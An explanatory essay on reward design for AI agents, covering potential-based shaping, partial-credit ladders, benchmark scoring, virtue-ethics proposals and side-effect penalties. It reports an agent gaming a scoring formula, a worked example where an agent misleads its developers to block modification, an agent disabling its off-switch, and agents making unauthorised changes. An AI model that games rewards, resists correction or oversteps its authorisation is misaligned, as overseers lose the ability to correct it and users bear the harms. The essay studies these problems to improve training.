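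F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is at most 1, and training multiplies the value of a reward by γ for each step it lies in the future.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, illustrates the idea with a bicycle that can move between four positions in a row and then into the goal. Each ordinary move loses one point, and the final move earns 100. If a designer adds a bonus of three points for every move in the right direction, an ordinary move forward earns two points and a move back still loses one, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back again.

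Now suppose the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, with no discounting. A forward move still earns a bonus of 3, but a backward move loses 3. Going forward and back loses two points overall, just as it did before the designer added any bonuses, so repeating it lowers the bicycle's score.

The same cancellation happens on any route. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the bonuses for an attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁ and so on to a final state s_N. The discounted total is

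[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))]

The potential of s₁ appears once as +γΦ(s₁) and once as −γΦ(s₁), so it cancels. The same is true of every other state between the start and the end, which leaves

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential, Φ(s₀), is the same whatever the agent does, so if the final potential is zero, the bonuses change the total for every course of action by the same amount. An agent therefore gains nothing from the bonuses by going in loops. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) that was best before the bonuses were added is still best afterward. Klassen notes that the same is true of near-best policies, since every policy's value shifts equally.

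Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, potential-based bonuses are the only changes to the reward that are safe in every task. Without knowing more about the task, a designer can't rule out that any other kind of bonus will make a worse policy look best.

### Where the guarantee fails

The cancellation depends on what happens at the end of an attempt. In an example from Grześ, one possible ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second. But with the bonuses, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above about 0.1, and training normally uses a value much closer to 1.

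The solution is to set the potential to zero at the end of every attempt, including attempts cut off by a limit on time or steps. The agent then loses all its accumulated credit on the last move. An agent that completes nine of a task's ten steps before running out of time finishes with no more credit than an agent that completed none.

These bonuses give group-relative training nothing new to compare if it scores each attempt by a single total. All the attempts at a task begin in the same state, so if there is no discounting, the bonuses add the same amount to every total, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. If all the attempts failed, their advantages are still zero. The bonuses can help algorithms that update their estimates after each step, though.

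*Tev* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, therefore deliberately gives up the guarantee. It measures progress by grading the agent's workspace from 0 to 1, and this grade is the potential. An attempt earns λ times the potential of its final workspace, plus 1 if the submitted work passes, where λ sets the weight of partial progress. Failed attempts can then have different totals, so the model can learn from a group of attempts that all fail.

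Under this rule a pass earns 1 + λ and a failure earns at most λ, so any single success beats any single failure. But a policy that never passes can still average more than one that sometimes does. If λ is 0.5, a policy that passes 30% of the time and makes no progress otherwise averages 0.45. A cautious policy that never passes but always reaches a potential of 0.95 averages 0.475, so training would favour it. An appendix to *Tev* sets limits on when such a reversal can occur. A smaller λ makes a reversal less likely. With λ at 0.1, the policy that sometimes passes averages 0.33 and the cautious one 0.095.

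Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only which policy is best, and an agent may still take a long time to find that policy. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that learning speed can depend heavily on the agent's initial estimates of what its actions are worth. They trained agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid using the best possible potential, which is the true value of each position. Agents whose estimates started at −1 or 1 had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. Those that started at 0 learned quickly but took longer to become consistent, while those that started at 0.01 learned quickly and became consistent sooner.

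Discounting can also turn a small improvement into a penalty. With γ at 0.99, a move from a potential of 50 to one of 50.5 earns a bonus of 0.99 × 50.5 − 50 = −0.005. Müller and Kudenko show that any potential that varies continuously will give the bonus the wrong sign for some small changes. These errors cancel over a whole attempt, but early in training they can make an agent less likely to take useful steps.

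*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based bonuses sped up learning only marginally more than ordinary ones on a humanoid robot. Their effect depended much less on their size, however, which spares the designer some tuning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that each ordinary bonus also gives a system something new to exploit.

### Ladders and progress markers

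Most developers who use partial credit for language models divide a task into stages and give marks for each stage an attempt reaches, rather than calculating potentials. For code, the best-known version rewards the fraction of tests passed, but this doesn't help a model whose programs fail every test.

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, met this problem with competitive programming tasks. They estimated that about 60% of failures came from wrong output and another 25% from programs that printed nothing at all. Some of the silent programs read the input and calculated a value but never printed it, a mistake that a programmer could fix with one command. The researchers built a ladder of rewards that starts below the tests:

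| Stage reached | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program has a syntax error | 0 |
| It has valid syntax | 0.2 |
| It runs without crashing | 0.4 |
| It prints something | 0.6 |
| It passes k out of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

The reward combined this ladder score, weighted 0.6, with a security score, weighted 0.4. After training, the best version wrote programs with valid syntax for 60% of prompts, compared with 45% before reinforcement learning. It was also the only version to pass any test.

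These results are very weak evidence for the ladder. The evaluation used 20 prompts, so the syntax gain is three programs and the testing success is one. Two other versions trained with reinforcement learning produced valid syntax on 15% and 25% of prompts, less than the starting model. Sijwali and Saha call the work a pilot and say it still needs a comparison with a pass-or-fail reward. The reported average rewards are also hard to reconcile with the ladder. Every program received full marks for security, so a model with valid syntax on 60% of prompts should average at least 0.47, but the paper reports 0.41.

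The design also has a weakness. A program that ignores the problem and prints a single word earns 0.6, more than half of the maximum. A model that has learned to write such programs can improve its score only by passing a test, which was the original difficulty.

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, gave partial credit to an agent that wrote programs to train a predictive model on a dataset and submit its predictions. Many of the programs failed before loading the data. The researchers inserted commands that print a short message after each stage, such as "loaded data" or "trained model", and searched the output for these messages. A complete failure earned −10, and each message added 0.1. A program with valid predictions received its score on the task, usually between −1 and 1.

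A separate copy of the original language model, which training never changes, inserts the messages, with instructions to place each one only after the program has performed the corresponding operation. If the agent being trained inserted them, it could earn credit by printing "trained model" without training anything. The agent could still cheat, because the search covers only the printed text and would presumably match the same words if the agent had written them. But the agent's example instructions don't list the messages, and printing all seven would raise a failed program's reward only from −10 to −9.3.

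Yang and colleagues compared training with and without the markers on three tasks. With markers, the average score rose faster and settled sooner, even though the comparison excluded the marks for progress. Runs without markers more often failed to produce any valid program. This is better evidence than the SecureCodeRL pilot, but it covers only three tasks. The paper's headline result is that a small trained model beat the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet by an average of 22% on 12 tasks. That result reflects the whole method, including a correction that stops training from favouring programs that finish quickly. The researchers also chose tasks on which the untrained model produced at least one valid program in 128 attempts, so the experiment doesn't show that markers can help with a task the model has never completed.

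Their work includes another case of gaming under an outcome reward. In one task, the agent had to find the phrase in a tweet that conveyed its sentiment. When only the final score counted, the agent skipped machine learning and wrote a program that used the scoring formula to search the test tweets for a good phrase. The researchers think it chose a method that didn't need the training data because loading the data was difficult and earned nothing by itself.

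### Checkpoints in agent benchmarks

Benchmarks use similar stages to evaluate finished agents. TheAgentCompany, which sets tasks in a simulated software company, divides each task into checkpoints worth points. An attempt that earns every point scores 1, and any other attempt scores half the fraction of points it earned. With five equal checkpoints, an agent that reaches four scores 0.4, and reaching the fifth raises the score to 1.

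This rule gives credit for progress but much more for finishing. Other schemes leave very different gaps between the scores for an incomplete attempt and a success.

| Scheme | Highest score without success | Score for success |
|---|---|---|
| Sijwali and Saha's ladder, with 15 tests | 0.97 | 1 |
| Yang and colleagues' markers | −9.3 | Usually −1 to 1 |
| *Tev* | λ | 1 + λ |
| TheAgentCompany, with five equal checkpoints | 0.4 | 1 |

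The right gap between partial and full credit depends on whether anyone can use the incomplete work. In training, a wide gap makes a system less likely to stop at partial progress when it could sometimes finish the task.

Benchmarks can avoid choosing a gap by reporting both the success rate and the average score. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) does this for 275 data-science tasks that agents carry out on a real desktop computer. A program checks the files the agent leaves behind and gives a score between 0 and 1. The benchmark counts a score of 0.95 or more as a success, which allows for small differences in rounding or formatting.

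GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, succeeded on 24.5% of tasks and had an average score of 0.55. Since each success scored at least 0.95, its failed attempts must have averaged about 0.4. The success rate alone would not distinguish this agent from one that achieved nothing on the tasks it failed. An average of 0.4 doesn't mean users got 40% of the value, though. For charts, the program checks titles, axis labels and legends as well as the data, and a well-labelled chart of the wrong data could do more harm than no chart.

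The average score also helped to explain the failures. Rahman and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-4o's actions from 15 to 50 per task to see whether it was running out of time. The success rate rose only to 25.8%, and the average score only from 0.55 to 0.57, so the extra actions had brought the unfinished work hardly any closer to completion. The success rate alone could not have shown this, because it doesn't count progress on tasks the agent fails to finish.

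## The case for scoring how a task is done

Partial credit measures how much of a task an agent completed, but not how it did the task. A company might score how a task is done because that predicts results. For example, an agent that skips identity checks will sooner or later pay an impostor. Some philosophers and AI researchers go further and argue that how an action is done can be part of the goal, so it would matter even if the results were the same.

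### Lucky hits and skilled misses

The philosopher Ernest Sosa developed an account of performances as part of his theory of knowledge. His usual example is archery. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, and adroit if it shows the archer's skill. It is apt if it hits the target because of that skill.

A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt. Suppose a skilled archer shoots well, but a gust of wind blows the arrow off course and a second blows it back. The arrow hits the target because of the second gust, so the hit doesn't show the archer's skill.

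| Shot | Accurate | Adroit | Apt | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled archer hits in still air | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Skilled archer hits after two gusts | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| Beginner hits by luck | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Skilled archer misses because of a gust | No | Yes | No | 0 |
| Beginner misses | No | No | No | 0 |

Pass-or-fail scoring gives an archer the same score for a lucky hit as for a skilled one, and gives a skilled archer who misses the same score as a beginner who misses. Partial credit for landing near the target wouldn't solve this, because a gust could carry the skilled archer's arrow further from the target than the beginner's.

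Sosa told Marshall (2016), in *The Virtue Epistemologists*, that a competent attempt is better than an incompetent one, and that success through competence is better than success through luck. He means better as an attempt, whatever it leads to.

Skill also includes choosing which shots to take. Sosa imagines a huntress, Diana, who hits a distant animal in poor light and a strong wind. Her aim is superb, so the shot is apt, but it was a poor choice, especially if she had only one arrow left. Sosa calls a shot fully apt if the archer also judged the risk well. A review of his later book *Epistemic Explanations* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him as saying that achievement comes in degrees. Similarly, an agent that calculates a refund from an illegible receipt may do the calculation well, but it should have asked the customer instead of relying on that receipt.

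This account supports scoring skill, but not honesty or care. Sosa points out that a hunter who is an assassin can take a shot that is fully apt and also a horrible murder, because aptness depends only on the aims that belong to hunting. By the same reasoning, the quick agent in the refund task may have issued its refunds aptly. The missing identity check counts against the attempt only if verifying the customer was part of the attempt's aim.

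Sosa finds the same idea in Aristotle's ethics. Aristotle observed that people can produce a grammatical sentence by chance or under someone else's direction, but those proficient in grammar produce it from their own knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) makes a similar point about honesty. People who deal honestly only because it is good policy, or because they fear being caught, are not acting as an honest person would. An honest person treats the fact that a statement would be a lie as a strong reason not to make it.

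A trained system may behave honestly only because honest transcripts score well. The entry warns against attributing a virtue to someone because of one action, or even a series of similar ones, especially without knowing their reasons. A score for how a task is done therefore measures conduct, and evaluators need other evidence to draw conclusions about the system's character.

### Promoting honesty honestly

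Peli Grietzer applies ideas from virtue ethics to AI in two essays, *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* (2023) and The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026). He argues that some values have the form "promote x x-ingly". People who care about honesty want more of it, in themselves and in others, but try to promote it only by honest means. Grietzer makes the same argument about promoting peace peacefully and science scientifically.

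The later essay asks how the thought people put into activities such as mathematics and friendship contributes to a good life. Grietzer concludes that doing mathematics is both a means and an end. If only thinking well mattered, mathematics would be a kind of ritual, but mathematicians want to advance their subject. If the work were valuable only for what it leads to, it would be hard to say where the value lies, since much of what good mathematics leads to is more mathematics. Grietzer draws on the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that good mathematics tends to produce more good mathematics, and he calls an activity that sustains and develops itself in this way a practice.

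An AI that promoted mathematics mathematically would try to influence the field only by producing good work. But it isn't always clear which actions count as doing mathematics. Grietzer asks whether a mathematician is doing mathematics while taking the bus to the office, and whether an AI would be doing it while it "harvests Earth for compute". He thinks such questions have answers, but he doesn't rely on mathematics alone to answer them. Qualities such as honesty, kindness and respect apply to every activity, including obtaining resources for other activities. He calls these qualities adverbial practices, because they concern how an agent does whatever it is doing.

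### Why neither a total nor a prohibition is enough

Grietzer argues that an AI designed to maximise its transparency over its lifetime would have a reason to deceive people today if that secured more transparency later. It would also have a reason to seize power, because people might otherwise modify it to be less transparent.

He describes a similar problem in science, citing the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright. Scientists who cared only about spreading the truth would probably use fraud and propaganda to promote whatever they believed. Science would then have no way to find out which of them was right. When scientists restrict themselves to scientific methods, the evidence can correct their mistakes.

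Grietzer thinks the same is true of kindness. People know fairly well what a kind act looks like now, but they have a much poorer idea of what a world with the most possible kindness would be like. A system that maximised a measure of total kindness would probably game the score and produce something other than the kindness people want.

Prohibitions have different weaknesses. Grietzer reports a common view that an advanced AI would find ways around rules such as "never lie", or get rid of them. Such rules also require too little. *Aligning to Virtues*, a 2026 online essay, points out that someone who never lies can still mislead people, whereas an honest person tries to make sure that others have understood. In the refund task, an agent could make no false statements and still let the customer believe she can't return the lamp.

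### The formula, worked with numbers

Grietzer proposes a formula that falls between maximising a total and obeying a prohibition. Every possible action receives a rating for the quality in question, such as honesty. The agent then values an action a as follows:

U(a) = f(x(a)) + g(E[X | a])

Here x(a) is the honesty of the action itself, and E[X | a] is the total honesty the agent expects from its later actions if it takes this one. Both f and g have upper limits, and g's is lower. In a fuller version, Grietzer adds a third term for everyone else's future honesty.

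He gives no numbers, so the ones here are only an illustration. Suppose honesty runs from 0 to 1, f is 10x, and g is 3X/(X + 10), which approaches 3 but never reaches it. A manager asks the agent for a report on its work, and the agent has three options:

| Option | Honesty now | Expected future total | f | g | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a full report | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Leave out minor details and use the time to build a log that improves later reports | 0.95 | 30 | 9.5 | 2.25 | 11.75 |
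| Lie to gain permanent control of all reporting, then be honest | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The agent builds the log, accepting a small loss of openness now for a large improvement later. It refuses to lie, even though lying would produce by far the most total honesty. An agent that maximised total honesty would lie, and one that always took the most honest action available would give the full report.

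Since g is always below 3, no future benefit can make up for a loss of more than 0.3 in present honesty. A limit on g that is too high won't prevent lying. With a limit of 20, the lie would be worth 21 and the full report 20, so an agent with only those two options would lie.

This approach also has a weakness. Suppose the agent expects a future total of 1,000, so that g is 2.97. It could gain almost nothing by promoting honesty further, but it could still lose a lot. If its developers planned a change that would reduce the future total to zero, cooperating with full honesty would be worth 10. Blocking the change through an action with an honesty of 0.75 would be worth 7.5 + 2.97 = 10.47, so the agent would mislead its developers to prevent the change.

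Lowering the limit on g from 3 to 1 would reverse that choice, because blocking the change would then be worth only about 8.5. A designer could also make corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) one of the qualities the agent values. The formula therefore weakens the motive to resist modification, but how much depends on limits Grietzer does not specify.

### What training would require

An appendix to the essay in The Gradient considers how reinforcement learning might produce such an agent. Training would reward actions that show the chosen quality, but the reward for the total amount of that quality would level off as the amount grew. A reward model, probably based on a language model, would rate the actions. Grietzer sets four conditions for this to work.

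The quality being scored must be natural enough for training to generalise. For example, reinforcing honest actions in some situations must make the system more likely to act honestly in new ones.

Acting well must also build the resources needed to keep acting well. Grietzer gives the example of someone who dreams of becoming a great actor. One route is to become President of the United States first and then use the fame to attract good directors. Another is to start in a regional theatre, where good performances lead to better directors and roles. The second route builds skills and a reputation that are less useful for other purposes, but it has to help the person's acting roughly as much as the presidency would. Otherwise, an agent that cared about acting would do better to seek power first.

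The third condition is that the system can become more capable without losing the quality. A kind engineering manager, for example, can learn many techniques that make them more effective without making them less kind, even if the most effective managers are ruthless. Training has to make this possible for every ability that developers want.

Finally, developers must be able to use a successfully trained model to build a better reward model, one that human experts judge to be closer to what they mean by the quality. Developers could then repeat the process.

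Grietzer reports no experiment, so the appendix describes what would have to be true for the method to work. In *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, he was agnostic about whether ordinary reinforcement of actions that appear honest would produce an agent that follows his formula. He thought this might require a more sophisticated reward, or some feature typical of human minds and the human world.

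### Is the idea circular?

A reader of the 2023 essay called the idea tautological and expected it to lead to circular arguments. Grietzer replied by pointing to his formula, but the reader answered that more elaborate sentences couldn't remove the circularity.

The formula takes each action's rating as given, so it isn't circular, but producing the ratings is difficult. If a piece of mathematics is excellent partly because it leads to more excellent mathematics, a judge seems to need to know what excellence is before rating anything.

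Grietzer doesn't offer this as a definition. He compares it to the fact that a healthy tiger will tend to still be healthy in five minutes. That reveals something essential about health, but it is equally true of humans, so it can't define a healthy tiger. He also suggests PageRank, a method of ranking web pages, as a partial model. A page ranks highly if other highly ranked pages link to it, which sounds circular, but a program can start with rough values and recalculate them until they settle. People might similarly build up an idea of excellent mathematics from simpler merits such as clear explanations and strong theorems, though Grietzer doubts that this is a complete account.

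*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), by Steven Byrnes, raises a more serious doubt about the ratings. Byrnes argues that ideas such as manipulation and corrigibility depend on confused intuitions about free will, and that an AI would rely on those intuitions less as it got better at predicting people. It might then manipulate people while regarding this as helpful counsel. He notes that people do something similar, which is why books have titles like *How to Win Friends and Influence People* rather than *How to Manipulate People into Liking You*.

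If Byrnes is right, qualities of this kind may fail Grietzer's first condition. One commenter was more hopeful, arguing that a general intelligence probably solves problems by dividing them into parts. The processes working on those parts must avoid hijacking one another, so the commenter thought some natural form of non-manipulation should exist. Byrnes replied that the human mind isn't divided into modules so literally. The commenter admitted that the argument doesn't specify what the natural concept would be, so it offers little help to anyone writing a reward function now.

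This doubt applies much less to concrete procedures. A transcript can show whether an agent asked the security questions before it opened the account, and checking this doesn't require a theory of free will.

A reader of The Gradient similarly objected that if a machine's nature is to optimise, Grietzer's principle becomes "optimize optimization optimally", which is empty. The principle does lack content until someone specifies x, but a designer can choose honesty. The reader also objected that choosing honesty imposes human norms on machines from outside, although Grietzer criticises people who override a practice's own methods. The reader eventually accepted human virtues as the best available "prosthetic". That may be enough for anyone writing a task specification, since the people who rely on the system are human.

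### Redescribing any policy as maximising something

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and an agent that maximises utility tries to make that number as high as possible. In a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven agents*, one participant said that anything that makes decisions implies a utility function. If so, there may seem to be no difference between acting honestly and maximising something.

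Another participant replied that this is true only "in a boring sense". In a standard model of decision-making, some policies don't maximise any useful function of the states the agent can bring about. A commenter who agreed gave the example of an agent that should copy information about certain events to a log. A designer might reward the agent for keeping the difference between the log and the events small, but the agent could then change the events to match the log.

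Suppose an agent must log every customer complaint. If its score depends only on whether the log matches the complaints received, it can get a perfect score by discouraging customers from complaining and keeping an empty log. The designer wants the log to match because the agent recorded whatever complaints came in. This requirement is about how the agent does the task, and the final log and list of complaints don't show whether the agent met it.

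Grietzer accepts that anyone can rewrite a policy as a utility function, and his own formula is a utility function. He cares about what the function depends on. For the agents he calls consequentialist, the value of an entire course of events hardly depends on whether the agent itself performed a particular act, whereas in his formula it depends heavily on the honesty of the present act. Similarly, a reward function can score how a task is done if it takes the full transcript into account, whether or not anyone describes the trained system as a maximiser.

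### Does manner matter apart from its effects?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* describes Linda Zagzebski's argument that a good cup of coffee from a reliable machine is no better than an equally good cup from an unreliable one. A reliable machine is worth having because it usually makes good coffee, but its reliability adds nothing to a cup it has already made. By the same reasoning, a correct refund from a careful agent is no better than the same refund from a careless one.

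Zagzebski directed the argument at theories that value reliable ways of forming beliefs only because they tend to produce true ones. Her own solution is to reject the comparison with a machine and its product. People treat the motive as part of the action they are judging, and she suggests that knowledge likewise includes how a person reached the truth.

Other philosophers reply that success through one's own ability earns credit that lucky success doesn't. This argument applies better to evaluating agents than to evaluating refunds. The customer has no reason to care who deserves credit for her $40 refund, but a company choosing between two agents might.

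Berit Brogaard argues that the source of a thing can give it value. The usual example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, which people value more than an exact copy. The example shows that history can matter, but not that it matters for every product. Hardly anyone would value a refund more because of its history, for instance.

J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis argue against the principle behind the coffee argument, which is that skill adds no value to a success because its only purpose was to produce that success. By the same reasoning, skill should add no value to a failure, because it didn't achieve that purpose. Skill would then never add value to an attempt, and a skilled miss would be no better than a clumsy one. Carter and Jarvis find the equivalent conclusion about beliefs unacceptable, though other philosophers dispute their reasoning.

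The coffee argument is most convincing when people want only the product, and less so when they also care about how they are treated. Suppose an agent invents a story to persuade a customer to accept a refund she would have accepted anyway. She receives the right amount and loses nothing, but she can still reasonably object to the lie. For her, acceptable service included honesty, so a specification that leaves it out is incomplete.

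A commenter on *Aligning to Virtues* objected by asking whether anyone would want the US aviation regulator run by an AI that was completely honest and fair but didn't think hard about consequences, since what people care about is whether planes crash. Another commenter replied that a cold calculator aiming only to prevent crashes would destroy all the planes, which the first called a strawman. Both examples are extreme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, virtuous people do consider consequences, because ignoring them would be reckless. A sensible score for the regulator would cover both crashes and honesty.

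### When good conduct doesn't promote itself

Grietzer's proposal requires the chosen quality to be self-promoting. For example, acting honestly must usually lead to more honesty later. He accepts occasional exceptions. If a billionaire offered $100 billion for mathematical research on condition that the mathematician Jacob Lurie do some long division by hand, the long division would do more for mathematics than Lurie's best theorem. Such conflicts undermine the proposal only if they are common.

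The first commenter on *Aligning to Virtues* thought that, in a world of competing AI systems, one that played fair would be in a poor position against a rival willing to do whatever it took to win. Grietzer argues that the rival would have problems of its own. He imagines a democratic government that sets up a secret police force to eliminate opponents of democracy, and increases the force's funding whenever it reports finding one. The police then have a reason to keep finding opponents, and may come to distort the government they serve. Similarly, an AI that used deception to promote honesty could strengthen deceptive processes within itself, whereas each success by honest means would reinforce honesty.

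This is a reason to think dishonest methods have hidden drawbacks, but it doesn't show that those drawbacks outweigh the advantage of winning. The evidence is also an analogy with governments rather than a comparison of AI systems.

A related problem, which a participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out, is that more power generally gives an agent more ability to act virtuously. An AI that valued equality, for example, might take control to enforce it. Grietzer's formula discourages this only if taking control gets a low rating as an action. An agent that valued only honesty could announce its plans and then carry them out without lowering the first term of the formula. It would also need to value qualities such as respect and peacefulness, and Grietzer acknowledges that these qualities must be compatible with one another and with the training that makes the system capable.

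Some qualities probably promote themselves more than others. An agent that admits its mistakes may earn trust and receive more work, but users may prefer one that flatters them. An identity check does little to bring about more identity checks, but the company in the refund task can still require one because it protects customers.

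## Ways to write manner into an objective

To score manner, a designer needs a number for how the system behaved and a rule for combining that number with the outcome. Some measures compare the world with how it would have been if the system had done nothing. Others check a record of the system's behaviour against written rules, compare its movements with recorded examples, or grade each step of its work.

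### Penalties for side effects

A side effect is a change that the task didn't require. Designers can't list every possible side effect in advance, so researchers have looked for general penalties. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe two cases that a penalty should treat differently. An agent crossing a room could save a little time by walking into a vase, while an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Both actions are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible actions would save the vase but also prevent the omelette. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

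total reward = r − β × d

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline state, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds gained by breaking the vase but not the value of an omelette.

A penalty for side effects needs a baseline to compare the world against. If the baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, the penalty also covers changes that the agent didn't cause. In one simulated test, a conveyor belt carried a sushi dish to a hungry person, and some agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt, so the person couldn't eat it. The baseline can instead be the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. In a second test, an agent with this baseline earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have destroyed it, then put the vase back because an intact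 vase counted as a departure from the baseline. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems, since the agent is then penalized for each change only once.

The measure d also needs care. Relative reachability is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b, s) − R(c, s), 0)

N is the number of states, b is the baseline state and c is the current state. R(b, s) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent could get from b to state s.

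In another test, the quickest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where the agent can't get it out. A longer route pushes the box sideways. Suppose there are 20 states, all reachable if the agent does nothing. If 8 remain reachable after the corner push and 18 after the sideways push, the penalties are 0.6 and 0.1. If the longer route takes two extra moves and each loses one point, any β above 4 makes it the better choice. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gave both pushes the maximum penalty and failed this test.

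Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals alongside the real one. The penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue them:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty ÷ scale

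Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still earn on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The scale is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). For example, suppose an agent could still earn 10, 8 and 2 on three auxiliary goals if it does nothing, and 4, 8 and 3 if it breaks a machine. The sizes of the changes add up to 7 and the scale is 20, so with λ at 0.67 the agent loses about 0.23 reward for breaking the machine. Gains count as well as losses because an agent that disabled its off-switch would become better able to pursue almost any goal.

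The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in small grid environments. They reason that an action that interferes with many arbitrary goals will probably interfere with the right one too. But the agent never finished its task when λ was above 1. A version that learned without a model of its environment still disabled its off-switch, because its penalty didn't capture most of the delayed effect.

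Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in tiny simulated worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty for larger systems. It replaces the Qᵢ with any numerical scores, such as ratings from small language models, and adds up how much each score differs between the proposed action and a cautious default. This is far easier to compute, but the penalty covers only what the scores measure.

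For agents that work with business records, the specification can list the permitted changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines side effects as every change the agent made that the user did not authorise, apart from minor bookkeeping. A program finds them by comparing the list of changes made with the list of changes authorised. If a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent replies but also comments on the internal incident ticket, the comment is a side effect.

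The benchmark tested 11 models on 201 office tasks. The agents met the goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs also included an unauthorised change. The 12.8% figure overstates the problem for ordinary requests, because in 45 of the tasks the request is ambiguous and the agent should ask a question, but the scoring counts the goal as met whatever the agent does. On the other 156 tasks, the share was 4.1%. Models differed widely. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal at almost the same rate (87.6% and 88.1%) but made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and 7.5% of runs. The measure records whether outsiders could see a change, but not how much harm it did.

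### Rules about a whole course of action

Many requirements concern the order of events. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels each of an agent's tools by its effect, such as only reading data, making a correctable change or doing something irreversible. A program then replays the agent's actions and checks three rules, so nobody has to interpret the transcript. The user must approve an irreversible action before the agent takes it. The agent must not repeat an action that would have a second effect, such as sending an email. It must also read a record before changing it.

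Kovalenko and Redchych classify refunds as irreversible, so in the refund task their first rule would catch an agent that sent money without the customer's agreement. None of their three rules would catch a missing identity check, so a designer would have to add a separate rule for it. Kovalenko and Redchych also trained small models on examples of good conduct. The models learned to ask for confirmation, but the habit carried over only partly to unfamiliar tools because it was tied to particular tool names.

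These checks return yes or no. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always stay below the limit" or "reach the goal within 30 seconds", can also measure how well the system kept a rule about a quantity such as speed or distance. The measure is called robustness, and it is a number whose size shows the margin by which the behaviour keeps the rule, if positive, or breaks it, if negative.

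For a rule that a quantity must be at most μ, the robustness at one moment is μ minus the quantity, as *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) sets out. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the standard rules for building up from there:

- "Always" takes the lowest value over the period.
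- "Eventually" takes the highest value over the period.
- "And" takes the lower of two values.
- "Not" reverses the sign.

Suppose a car must always drive at 45 km/h or less and must eventually come within 2 metres of its goal.

| Second | Speed (km/h) | 45 − speed | Distance to goal (m) | 2 − distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 5 | 36 | −34 |
| 2 | 43 | 2 | 24 | −22 |
| 3 | 44 | 1 | 12 | −10 |
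| 4 | 41 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The speed rule has a robustness of 1, the lowest value in its column, and the goal rule has a robustness of 1.5, the highest value in its column. The combined rule has the lower of the two, 1. If the car had reached 48 km/h in the third second, the speed rule and the combined rule would both have had a robustness of −3.

The example also shows two weaknesses. The "and" operator compares a number in kilometres per hour with one in metres, so the result depends on the choice of units unless the designer rescales them. The score for "always" depends only on the worst moment, so a car that touches 48 km/h once gets the same −3 as one that drives at 48 km/h throughout. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) lists many alternatives, including averages over time, and proposes one that combines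 the size of a violation with its timing.

Robustness adds little when a rule has no natural margin. For example, the logic can express the rule that an agent must not open an account until it has asked the security questions, but the agent can only follow that rule or break it.

Using such rules in training is difficult because they depend on history. Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), in *TGPO*, give the example of a robot that must reach region A and then region B. The robot's position alone doesn't show whether it has visited A. Their method divides a rule into subgoals with set times, such as reaching A at step 35 and B at step 120, and adds a record of progress to what the robot observes. The robot is then rewarded for approaching and reaching each subgoal and penalized for breaking constraints. Across five simulated environments, this raised the success rate by an average of 31.6% over the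 best alternative.

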